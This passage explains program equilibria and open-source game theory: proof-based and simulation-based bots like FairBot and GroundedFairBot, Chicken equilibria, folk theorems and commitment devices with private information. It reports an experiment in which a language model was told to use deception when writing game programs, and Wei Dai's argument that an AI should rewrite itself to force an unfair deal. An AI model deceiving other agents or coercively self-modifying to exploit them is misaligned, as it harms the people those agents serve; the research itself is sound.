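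Critch also showed that the two programs don't have to be copies. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it can find a proof, within its search limit, that the other will cooperate. The limit has to grow with the length of the other program's code. Any two fair programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if one limit is much larger than the other. Designers who have never met therefore have a reason to expect their programs to cooperate, which text matching cannot give them.

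The same theorem can also lead to defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs with a large enough search limit defect against each other, because each proves that the other will defect. This happens even though CUPOD cooperates by default and so looks more generous than FairBot.

Programs can cooperate without being certain of each other's moves. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When the search limits are large and q is at least one half, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.95, that is at least 90% of the time.

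They suggest that institutions could do something similar. Suppose two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and inspectors from each have confirmed the other's policy. A signed document predicting that both will cooperate could then be self-fulfilling without being a contract. This is an analogy, not a consequence of the theorem, because companies don't follow their bylaws as strictly as a computer follows code.

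FairBot's practical weakness is its search for a proof. Trying every text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With a 50-character alphabet, each extra character multiplies the number of texts by 50. A badly organised program may also have no short proof of cooperation even if it always cooperates, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

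### Running the other program

A program could avoid proofs by running the other program and copying its move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a solution, which Cooper and colleagues call εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, here 5%, the program cooperates without looking at the other program.

```
GroundedFairBot(other):
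    with probability 0.05:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return the move of other(GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose two of these programs meet, and each run draws a random number between 0 and 1, cooperating without simulating if the number is below 0.05. The original program draws 0.62, so it simulates its opponent. The simulated opponent draws 0.31 and starts a simulation of its own. That simulation draws 0.02 and cooperates. The simulated opponent copies this move, and the original program copies the simulated opponent, so it cooperates too.

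Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the average chain has 1/0.05 = 20 runs, counting the original. The chance that it goes beyond 100 runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that it never ends is zero. Since the last run always cooperates and every earlier run copies the one after it, the two programs always cooperate, not just 5% of the time.

Against DefectBot, GroundedFairBot cooperates by mistake 5% of the time. DefectBot's designer then gets an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, compared with 3 for submitting GroundedFairBot. If a designer switches to a program that cooperates with probability c, GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95c, and the designer gets 1.15 + 1.85c on average. This average reaches its maximum of 3 when c is 1, so no switch raises the designer's average payoff, and two copies of GroundedFairBot are an equilibrium. The other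 program cannot cooperate only in simulations, because it receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game.

A smaller ε makes GroundedFairBot harder to exploit but also slower. When ε is 1%, DefectBot's designer gets a payoff of only 1.03, but the average chain has 100 runs. If ε were above two thirds, the opposing designer would do better to submit DefectBot than a program that cooperates.

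Simulation works even when nobody can interpret the program being simulated, as long as that program finishes running. But with more than two players, the simulations can multiply so fast that the process never finishes. If each of three programs simulates both of the others 95% of the time, every run starts an average of 1.9 new ones. The tenth level then has about 600 simulations on average, and the chance that the whole process ever finishes is about 5%.

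Simulating one randomly chosen opponent keeps the process finite, but the program may not find out whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, and player 1 can take 3 units from one of them and give them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. A lone defector gets 11, or 8 if only player 1 punishes it. Punishment lowers its payoff below 6, to 5, only if the remaining player also defects. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

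Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε sets the number of levels of simulation. Each simulation receives the sequence with some numbers removed from the front, so it starts closer to the end. A program can then simulate all the others at every earlier level, and the process still finishes. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that text matching can.

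### Comparing the three methods

| | Text matching | Proof | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Any change ends cooperation | Cooperation survives if the new text still has a short enough proof | Cooperation survives if behaviour stays the same |
| Computing cost | One comparison of two texts | Exponential in the length of the proof for a blind search | An average of 20 runs on each side at 5% |
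| More than two players | Works if all the texts match | Works if each program requires proof that all the others cooperate | Needs shared random numbers in general |

Researchers disagree about whether proof or simulation takes less computation. Oesterheld argued for simulation because blind proof search takes so long. Critch and colleagues reply that the search doesn't have to be blind. Two FairBots finish almost at once if they first try the known proof that FairBots cooperate. This works for programs that resemble FairBot, but someone still has to find a suitable proof for an unfamiliar program. Simulation doesn't require finding a proof, though each run can take a lot of computation if the other program is large.

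### Tournaments and experiments

The tournaments and experiments described here tested whether real designers and language models can use visible code or visible strategies. Most used the Prisoner's Dilemma, and none used Chicken.

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Entrants could submit any program. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), attempts to analyze the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. The programming language used in a tournament the following year included a protected way to simulate opponents.

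The 2013 result shows that access to source code doesn't guarantee cooperation, but it comes from a single tournament, and the outcome depended on which programs people entered. A program that plays randomly has an advantage against one that simulates its opponent once, because the simulated move may differ from the real one.

Language models may be better at this kind of analysis. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% of the time with all the names in the code scrambled. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. The opponent was always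 the same simple program, so the models didn't have to analyze two programs reasoning about each other.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the opponent's colour costs the opponent 2 points. The model's objective was either to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so using deception where that would help. Each pairing had 10 independent runs of 10 stages. At every stage, the model wrote a new Python program after seeing its opponent's previous one, and the two programs played 10 rounds.

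The cooperative agents lost a little to the other two kinds, and the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

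These results are weak evidence about one-shot cooperation through code. In a repeated game, a program can reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code, and the models' programs increasingly did so. They examined the opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, often becoming variants of Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

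Glass had players submit strategies in ordinary language instead of programs. In his game, one player, the dictator, can keep a sum of 60 or share it equally with the other, the recipient. The dictator's strategy may depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair of texts and decided what the dictator would do, making 81 decisions in total.

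| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with me | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share unconditionally | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.43 |

The table leaves out four other conditional strategies, which scored between 52.86 and 56.30. When Glass repeated the judging with two other models, their decisions matched the original ones in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

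As with FairBot, when two Mirrors meet, sharing and not sharing are both consistent with their rules. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for FairBots, but for Mirrors the judging model chose sharing. Glass acknowledges that this choice came from the judge rather than the strategy, so another judge could have chosen differently.

The payoffs also favoured conditional cooperation. Glass measured them on a logarithmic scale, on which a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the other player's cooperation raises a player's payoff by 3, and its own cooperation lowers its payoff by 1. The dictator game also has no equivalent of the crash in Chicken, because the recipient makes no move.

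### Machine-checked results

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The paper confirms that FairBots with large search limits cooperate with each other, and settles what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD.

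Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD, which suggests that the two should make opposite moves. However, swapping the words in the programs doesn't swap them in their proof system. Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system that treats the two words symmetrically, so swapping them turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length, and the programs must make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit FairBot, it must be the one that defects. The result holds for every search limit, but only for proof systems with this symmetry.

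They also studied a set of eight programs that included FairBot, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Mutual cooperation paid 2 and mutual defection 0, while a player who exploited the other got 3 and left it with −1. The equilibria, in which designers could also choose programs at random, fell into three groups:

- Both programs always cooperate, and each designer gets 2.
- Both programs cooperate 11/18 of the time, and each designer gets 1.5 on average.
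- Both programs always defect, and each designer gets 0.

In every equilibrium with full cooperation, each designer chose FairBot with probability at least 1/9. No other program appeared in all of them.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common, to see which equilibria the populations would reach. Every population ended in full cooperation with a smaller set of programs, and 97.5% did with a set of ten.

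The outcomes of two pairings in the original set depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that another proof search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that such proofs do not fit within the search limit. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. The finding is therefore fairly stable, though it depends on which programs the researchers included.

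### Partial transparency

The programs discussed so far can read either all of the other's code or, as in ordinary game theory, none of it. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only the probability of each program the opponent could be. Their version of FairBot adds up the probabilities of the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold.

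For example, suppose the threshold is 60%, and the program's information gives a 70% chance that the opponent is FairBot and a 30% chance that it is DefectBot, so the program cooperates. If the opponent is DefectBot, the program gets 0, which could not have happened if it had read the full code. A threshold above 70% would have prevented this, but it would also have prevented cooperation with FairBot.

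Duclaux and colleagues varied how much the programs could learn about each other in the eight-program Prisoner's Dilemma. Some tests made it hard to tell apart programs that behaved similarly, and others made it hard to tell apart programs with similar code. At every threshold they tested, more transparency generally increased both the highest level of cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the level simulated populations reached. The exceptions were some narrow ranges at low transparency.

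The effect of disclosure depends on whether the visible information reveals a change in behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues define an undetectable deviation as replacing a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the designer prefers. They prove that if both designers can always do this, and neither chooses programs at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game without visible code.

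This theorem also applies beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it leaves only mutual defection. In Chicken, it leaves the two outcomes in which one driver goes Straight and the other Swerves, so this kind of information cannot sustain an equilibrium in which both Swerve.

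## Cooperative and one-sided equilibria in Chicken

When programs can read each other's full source code, Chicken has an equilibrium in which both drivers Swerve. FairBot Swerves if it can prove that the other program will Swerve, and otherwise goes Straight. Löb's theorem applies as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the argument depends on the programs' rules, not the payoffs. Two FairBots with large enough search limits therefore both Swerve, and each designer gets 3.

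Neither designer can gain by switching to another program. If the new program goes Straight against FairBot, no proof exists that it Swerves, so FairBot goes Straight and the designer who switched gets 0. A program that always Swerves gets 3 if FairBot finds the proof and 1 if it doesn't. Randomising doesn't help either, because FairBot Swerves only if it finds a proof that the other program will certainly Swerve. If the other program Swerves with probability c < 1, FairBot goes Straight and the other program earns c on average.

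Such a crash also hurts FairBot's designer, who gets 0 instead of the 1 that Swerving would have given. But the designer cannot intervene after submitting the program, so the threat is credible.

Simulation can also sustain cooperation with the standard payoffs. If GroundedFairBot Swerves without simulating its opponent 5% of the time, StraightBot's designer gets an average of 0.2 against it. The designer of a program that goes Straight only 10% of the time gets about 2.89, still less than the 3 from mutual Swerving.

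If the payoff for going Straight against a driver who Swerves were 6 instead of 4, the same program would average about 3.07 and be worth submitting. GroundedFairBot would go Straight almost as often as its opponent, but usually on different occasions, because the simulated opponent and the real one draw different random numbers. Cooper and colleagues found a similar weakness in a game in which three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. Without shared random numbers, a pirate who defects three quarters of the time can average more than 10.6 gold pieces. FairBot avoids this problem because it cooperates only when its opponent is certain to cooperate.

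The one-sided outcomes are equilibria as well. Suppose StraightBot meets SwerveBot, a program that Swerves whatever it reads. StraightBot's designer gets 4, the highest payoff in the table. SwerveBot's designer gets 1 and can't do better with another program, since any program that went Straight would get 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of moves is an equilibrium of the original game, the two programs that always make those moves are a program equilibrium.

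### The folk theorem for program games

Tennenholtz worked out every payoff that a program equilibrium can give. Game theorists call a result of this kind a folk theorem. A pair of payoffs can come from a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **It is feasible.** Some pair of strategies produces these payoffs on average. The programs may randomise, but each does so independently of the other.
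- **It is individually rational.** Each player gets at least the lowest payoff that its opponent can hold it down to. In Chicken this is the security value, 1.

To reach a given pair of payoffs, both designers submit the same version of CliqueBot, which lists a target strategy and a punishment for each player. The program plays its part in the target strategy if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and punishes any other program. In Chicken, punishing means going Straight, so a designer who submits a different program gets at most 1. No equilibrium can give a designer less than 1, because either designer can get at least 1 by submitting SwerveBot.

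Let p be the probability that the row player Swerves and q the probability that the column player does. The row player's expected payoff is p + 4q − 2pq, and the column player's is q + 4p − 2pq. The table gives some of the payoffs the theorem allows.

| Payoffs | Row player Swerves | Column player Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | always | always |
| 4, 1 | never | always |
| 1, 4 | always | never |
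| 3.5, 2 | half the time | always |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 69% of the time | 69% of the time |
| 1, 1 | 22% of the time | 22% of the time |

On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the allowed payoffs fill a four-sided area with corners at (1,1), (4,1), (3,3) and (1,4). The designers have no reason to prefer an outcome inside the area to one on the two outer edges, which run from (3,3) to the one-sided outcomes. Along those edges, they have opposite interests. Between (3,3) and (4,1), the column player loses 0.2 for every 0.1 the row player gains.

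The condition about independent randomising matters in some games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) gives the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone gets 10, a firm that stays out gets nothing, and if both enter, each gets 1. If the firms randomise independently, the best equal payoff is about 2.78 each. If they can ensure that exactly one enters, with equal odds of it being either firm, they average 5 each. The paper proves a folk theorem that includes such correlated outcomes, using commitment devices that jointly generate a random number.

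Under the standard payoffs in Chicken, correlating the drivers' choices makes no new payoffs possible, because independent randomising already reaches every weighted average of the payoffs in the four cells. Correlation would help if each driver got only 2 when both Swerve. The best equal payoff would then be about 2.08 each with independent randomising, and 2.5 each if a shared coin toss decided who goes Straight.

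In the model of Kalai and colleagues, a player may also decline to commit, and the other player's device can then respond only to the refusal. Declining doesn't protect a driver in Chicken, because the device can respond by going Straight. Fortnow (2008) extends Tennenholtz's theorem from programs without loops to general programs by reducing a player's payoff the longer its program runs.

If neither player randomises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem allows mutual cooperation and mutual defection. It rules out one player exploiting the other, because the victim would get 0 and can guarantee 1. In Chicken, a driver who Swerves against Straight gets exactly the 1 they can guarantee, so the theorem allows this outcome and excludes only the crash. Disclosure therefore adds the cooperative outcome to Chicken and keeps both one-sided ones.

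### When the default move decides the outcome

A program that searches for proofs needs a default move for when it finds none. The two programs below try to do the opposite of what the other driver does and differ only in their default move.

```
DefaultStraight(other):
    if there is a proof that other(DefaultStraight) = Straight:
        return Swerve
    return Straight

DefaultSwerve(other):
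    if there is a proof that other(DefaultSwerve) = Swerve:
        return Straight
    return Swerve
```

Both programs Swerve against StraightBot and go Straight against SwerveBot, but they get very different results against copies of themselves. The following derivation is original and assumes only that the proof system is sound.

1. Suppose DefaultStraight meets a copy of itself and finds a proof that the copy will go Straight.
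2. The copy runs the same search on the same text, so it finds the same proof and Swerves.
3. The system has then proved something false, which a sound system cannot do.
4. So neither program finds a proof. Both go Straight, and each designer gets 0.

The same argument, with "Straight" and "Swerve" swapped, shows that two copies of DefaultSwerve find no proof at any search limit. Both Swerve, and each designer gets 3. However, two copies of DefaultSwerve are not an equilibrium, because a designer who switches to StraightBot gets 4 and leaves the other with 1.

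If the two programs follow the same rule but have different texts, step 2 fails. For searches without a length limit, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives the same outcome. To prove that DefaultStraight will go Straight against such a program, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove that one of its own proof searches will fail. A system with a contradiction can prove anything, so Peano Arithmetic would then have proved that it has no contradictions, which the theorem rules out.

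Pairing DefaultStraight with DefaultSwerve gives a more surprising result. Let A be the sentence "DefaultStraight Swerves" and B the sentence "DefaultSwerve goes Straight". DefaultStraight Swerves if B has a proof, and DefaultSwerve goes Straight if A has a proof. The same two conditionals hold for a pair of FairBots, so by Löb's theorem both sentences are true when the search limits are large enough. DefaultSwerve's designer gets 4 despite the program's more timid default, and DefaultStraight's designer gets 1. A designer therefore cannot judge how a program will fare from its default move alone.

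The forum post *Modal Chicken* describes a similar program, CarefulBot, which is meant to Swerve only if the opponent does not. Its reported moves against StraightBot, SwerveBot and itself match those of DefaultSwerve. The post also proposes AstuteBot, which looks for a proof that the opponent would Swerve if the opponent could prove that AstuteBot goes Straight. AstuteBot reportedly goes Straight against CarefulBot, which Swerves, but AstuteBot Swerves against a copy of itself. These results are tentative because the post's author was unsure that the proofs were right.

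### Programs from different equilibria

FairBot is part of an equilibrium that gives 3,3, and StraightBot is part of one that gives 4,1. If one designer submits FairBot and the other submits StraightBot, both programs go Straight and each designer gets 0. Each designer may have chosen a best response to the program they expected to meet.

The same mistake does less harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where FairBot and DefectBot both defect and each designer gets 1, which is no worse than what either could have guaranteed. In Chicken, both designers end up below their security value. FairBot's designer could avoid this by submitting YieldBot, which Swerves against StraightBot and otherwise behaves like FairBot. YieldBot's designer then gets 1, and StraightBot's designer gets 4.

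Two designers who both want to cooperate can also crash. Suppose both use the text-matching program from the folk theorem, but one sets the target at 3,3 and the other at 3.5,2. Because the texts differ, each program treats the other as a cheat and goes Straight. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs a lot of coordination to achieve anything better than mutual punishment, which in Chicken is the crash.

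A milder punishment makes such mistakes less harmful. Mennen (2017), in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma*, extends proof-based programs to other games by starting from an ordinary equilibrium and choosing a target outcome that is better for everyone. Each program plays its part in the target outcome if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its original equilibrium strategy.

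In Chicken, the fallback could be the equilibrium in which each driver Swerves with probability 1/2. The program would then Swerve if it could prove that the other will Swerve, and otherwise toss a coin. Two such programs get 3 each. StraightBot's designer averages 2 against one of them, so would still do better by submitting the coin-tossing program. The coin-tossing program's designer averages 0.5 against StraightBot, compared with 0 for FairBot's designer.

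Programs that aim for the same outcome have a better chance of working together, even if they use different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, checked this for five programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the others. The other four cooperate in every pairing, and every pairing is an equilibrium:

- FairBot.
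- CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's cooperation.
- PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against DefectBot with at least a chosen probability.
- GroundedFairBot.

The pairing of FairBot with GroundedFairBot shows why this works. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that GroundedFairBot will cooperate. GroundedFairBot either copies FairBot's move or cooperates without looking, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. A proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates would therefore lead it to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both bots cooperate, much as two copies of FairBot would.

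The probability that PrudentBot requires must be low enough to allow for GroundedFairBot's blind cooperation. If GroundedFairBot cooperates blindly 5% of the time, a PrudentBot that requires 95% will cooperate with it, but one that requires 99% will defect.

Oesterheld proves these results only for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument for FairBot and GroundedFairBot also holds in Chicken, since it does not use the payoffs. In Chicken, however, PrudentBot's extra test requires the other program to go Straight against StraightBot. FairBot passes this test, but YieldBot fails it because it Swerves to avoid a crash, so PrudentBot goes Straight against YieldBot. YieldBot then finds no proof that PrudentBot will Swerve, and it goes Straight too. The two programs therefore crash into each other, although both would Swerve against FairBot.

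### Freaky Fairness

Designers could avoid these collisions if they all had a reason to choose the same target. Slepnev's algorithm for turning any game into a cooperative one, which he called Freaky Fairness, was an attempt to supply one. It assumes that the payoffs are sums of money that players can pass to one another. A later forum post, *Freaky unfairness*, sets out the steps:

1. Work out the security value of every group of players, meaning the total that the group can guarantee itself by acting together.
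2. Sort the other players into friends, whose source code is an exact copy of Freaky Fairness, and enemies, who are all the rest.
3. If there are no enemies, play the outcome with the highest total payoff. Then transfer money until each player has its Shapley value.
4. If there are enemies, play so as to hold their total payoff down to their security value as a group.

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide what a group earns. If the players join the group one at a time, each player's credit is the amount by which its arrival raises the group's security value. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

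In Chicken, each driver alone can guarantee 1, and the two together can guarantee a total of 6 by both Swerving. The driver who joins first adds 1 and the driver who joins second adds 5, so each driver adds 3 on average across the two orders. Two copies of Freaky Fairness both Swerve, which gives each driver 3 without any payment between them.

Transfers would matter if the payoff for going Straight against a driver who Swerves were 7. The highest total would then be 8, with one driver going Straight and the other Swerving. Each driver's Shapley value would be 4, so the driver who went Straight would have to transfer 3 to the other.

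Slepnev claimed that no group of players could gain by abandoning the algorithm together. *Freaky unfairness* refutes this with a three-player game. Each player nominates someone, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. A player alone can guarantee nothing, but any two can guarantee $300 by nominating the same person. The Shapley value gives each player $100. If two players abandon the algorithm, they can split the $300 and get $150 each.

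No other division of the money solves the problem. To keep all three possible pairs from leaving, each pair would need to receive a total of $300. The three pairs' totals would then add up to $900, but they always add up to $600 because each player belongs to two pairs. Mennen gives a similar example with three pirates dividing ten gold coins, where any two can agree to rob the third. Slepnev accepted the objection. Participants in the post's discussion concluded that Freaky Fairness still seems to be an ordinary equilibrium, since no single player gains by leaving it.

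This objection doesn't affect two drivers in Chicken. Together they can get at most 6, and neither can guarantee more than 1 alone, so they can't gain by leaving the agreement, either individually or together. But with transfers, the same is true of every division of the 6 that gives each driver at least 1, including 5 for one and 1 for the other, so stability alone doesn't determine the 3,3 split. Freaky Fairness reaches an equal split because its designer built the Shapley value into it.

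Freaky Fairness can serve as a convention for designers who already agree on what is fair, but designers who prefer another rule have no reason to adopt it unless they expect others to use it. It also recognises only exact copies of itself, so it goes Straight against both FairBot and StraightBot, and in each case both designers get 0.

### Private information

All of these results assume that the designers know the payoffs. In practice, a driver might know something about its own car that the other driver doesn't. Suppose some cars have armour, and the driver of an armoured car gets 2 instead of 0 in a crash. That driver can guarantee 2 by going Straight and will not accept a deal that gives it 1. Drivers of ordinary cars therefore have a reason to claim that theirs are armoured. An inspection would show whether a car has armour, but it might also reveal where the armour is weakest.

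DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study a similar problem between two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers to divide the territory, and if country 2 rejects the offer, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak, or which of two places contains country 2's vulnerable site. Country 1 would gain from attacking the right place but would lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack on a guess.

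Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover the vulnerable site, which would expose country 2 to an attack. It may therefore keep them out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 rejects, and the two countries go to war even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution makes disclosure depend on the other side's commitment. Each player submits a device that sets the player's move and whether to reveal the player's private information, and both can depend on the other player's device. For example, country 2's device could admit inspectors only if country 1's device accepts an agreed division and leaves the vulnerable site alone. If country 1 submits any other device, it learns nothing and faces punishment.

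With such devices, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games with private information. The equilibria can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player, judging only from its own private information, at least what the others could hold it down to. Earlier work by Françoise Forges allowed conditional commitments but no verified disclosure, so her equilibria also had to ensure that no player would gain by lying about its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because their players verifiably disclose that information.

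The devices in the theorem recognise only particular other devices, much as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program based on GroundedFairBot. It usually simulates the other programs and checks that they disclose their information and play their part in the agreement. With a small probability ε, it discloses or cooperates without completing these checks, so other players can exploit it slightly. In a game whose highest payoff is 4, a player could gain at most about 0.43 by switching to another program if ε is 5%, and about 0.08 if ε is 1%.

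Besides ordinary code disclosure, the scheme requires verifiable private facts and a shared source of random numbers. The players also have to show their code without revealing the information it is supposed to protect. One suggestion is to store the strategy and the private information in separate modules and reveal only the strategy module. Another is a sealed box, much like the arena for negotiating programs, in which copies of the agents read each other's code. The box releases only the moves and any information that the devices agreed to disclose, and it deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

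DiGiovanni and Clifton say neither human institutions nor AI systems currently have the transparency and commitment abilities their model assumes. Developers who work separately might also build devices that cannot verify each other. Even with compatible devices, the players need to agree on a target or accept several, because more than one efficient outcome may seem fair.

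## Who commits first when each can predict the other

It was Wei Dai who argued in 2009 that an AI should rewrite itself to demand an unfair agreement and be the first to prove it. In Chicken, that means becoming StraightBot, and the other side then has to Swerve. The argument has three premises:

1. Swerving is the best reply to a program that will certainly go Straight, because it pays 1 instead of 0.
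2. Disclosed code is fixed, and a unilateral proof leaves the other agent no way to avoid learning it.
3. The agent that reads the code chooses by consequences. It takes what it has read as given and picks whichever move then pays more.

If all three premises hold, the agent that discloses first gets 4 and the agent that reads its code gets 1. But the premises apply equally to both agents, so they don't settle which one will be first. Each gets more by going first, and if both become StraightBot before reading the other's code, both get 0.

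The first premise is arithmetic, and the second describes what a working proof of source code would provide. The third is a claim about how the player reading the code decides, and most replies to the argument reject it. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015), an introduction to the field, assumes it in stating that a player who convincingly commits to going Straight always wins against a rational opponent. The opponent cannot escape by declining to play, since declining amounts to Swerving.

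Disclosing first can also be an advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the first agent's program cooperates 40% of the time with a program that is certain to cooperate, and defects against every other program. A second agent that reads this program and cooperates gets 1.2 on average, slightly more than the 1 it would get by defecting, and the first agent gets 3.6. Disclosing DefectBot would leave the first agent with only 1, because the best reply to it is to defect. If both agents submit the 40% program, both defect and get 1, which either could have guaranteed, whereas the same clash in Chicken leaves both with 0.

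### Choosing programs at the same moment

The organisers of a program game could require both designers to submit simultaneously, so that neither can disclose first. The contest continues anyway, as the following original example shows. Each designer chooses one of three programs, and the table gives the resulting payoffs.

| | YieldBot | StraightBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **YieldBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
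| **StraightBot** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the designers consider only YieldBot and StraightBot, their payoffs are those of ordinary Chicken, with YieldBot in place of Swerve and StraightBot in place of Straight. StraightBot has the higher expected payoff whenever a designer thinks the other is less than 50% likely to submit StraightBot. Two designers who each put that chance at 30% will both submit StraightBot and crash.

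*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a model by Renou in which players first choose commitments and then choose moves. In a program game, nearly all the strategy is in the first phase. Once the designers submit their programs, those programs determine the moves, so any conflict over who gives way must occur in the choice of program.

FairBot changes this contest only if the other designer can anticipate it. Once the other designer's program is fixed, YieldBot does as well as FairBot against YieldBot and FairBot, and better against StraightBot, so YieldBot weakly dominates FairBot. A designer who knows only that the other program is fixed has no reason to choose FairBot.

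Now suppose the other designer predicts the choice and replies to it. The best reply to YieldBot is StraightBot, which leaves YieldBot's designer with a payoff of 1. StraightBot would get 0 against FairBot, so the best reply to FairBot is a program that cooperates, and FairBot's designer gets 3.

A designer is usually unsure which situation applies. Let a be the probability that the other designer predicts the program and replies to it, and b the probability that the other has settled on StraightBot regardless. In the remaining cases, the other has settled on FairBot or YieldBot, and the choice makes no difference. FairBot gains 2 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so it is better if 2a is greater than b. For example, FairBot is better if a is 20% and b is 30%.

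This gives a designer a reason to make the other designer expect FairBot and then submit YieldBot. A good enough predictor would foresee the switch and submit StraightBot. Which designer bases their choice on a prediction of the other's now matters more than the order in which the programs arrive.

### Logical order

Dai discussed this kind of dependence in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory. Yudkowsky had just published *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which outlines a rival to causal decision theory. A timeless agent chooses as though it controls the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs. It therefore cooperates with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

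Dai answered with a game in which such agents seem to lose. The game has three players, two of them timeless AIs that cannot rewrite themselves. A designer supplies the third, and the two AIs read its code. The organiser then picks two of the three at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows which opponent it has.

Suppose the designer submits an AI that follows causal decision theory and so defects. With the payoffs used here, which differ from Dai's, each of the two timeless AIs reasons that cooperating scores 3 against the other timeless AI and 0 against the defector, or 1.5 on average. Defecting scores only 1, because the other timeless AI would reason the same way and defect too. Both timeless AIs therefore cooperate, and the defector gets 4 whenever it plays. If the designer had submitted a third timeless AI, all three would have cooperated and the designer's AI would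 have got 3.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the timeless AIs decided to defect whenever the designer submitted a defector, to discourage that choice. He called the question of who acts first in timeless negotiations an open problem. Dai agreed that the order of events in time could not answer it, and said the theory needed a logical order of decisions.

Logical order is the order in which decisions depend on one another through prediction or proof, and it can differ from their order in time. Suppose driver B will choose a move tomorrow, and driver A works out today what B will do and locks in a reply. A acts first, but B's decision comes first in logical order because A's depends on it.

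Dai suggested that if A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A, then B decides logically first. B can treat A's move as a response to its own, while A has to take B's move as given.

Yudkowsky was uneasy with this because it would let an opponent in Chicken win every time by throwing out the steering wheel. A would have done better with less computing power, and he thought a rational agent should never regret having more. Since both drivers want to be logically first, he suspected that neither would be and that their decisions have no fixed order. Two FairBots also have no fixed order, because each one's move depends on a proof about the other's, and Löb's theorem settles both moves together.

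### Who gains from prediction

Another participant objected that deciding second looks bad only because of the examples people choose. In war, an army that knows the enemy's plan has the advantage. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the market price may each want the other to name a figure first.

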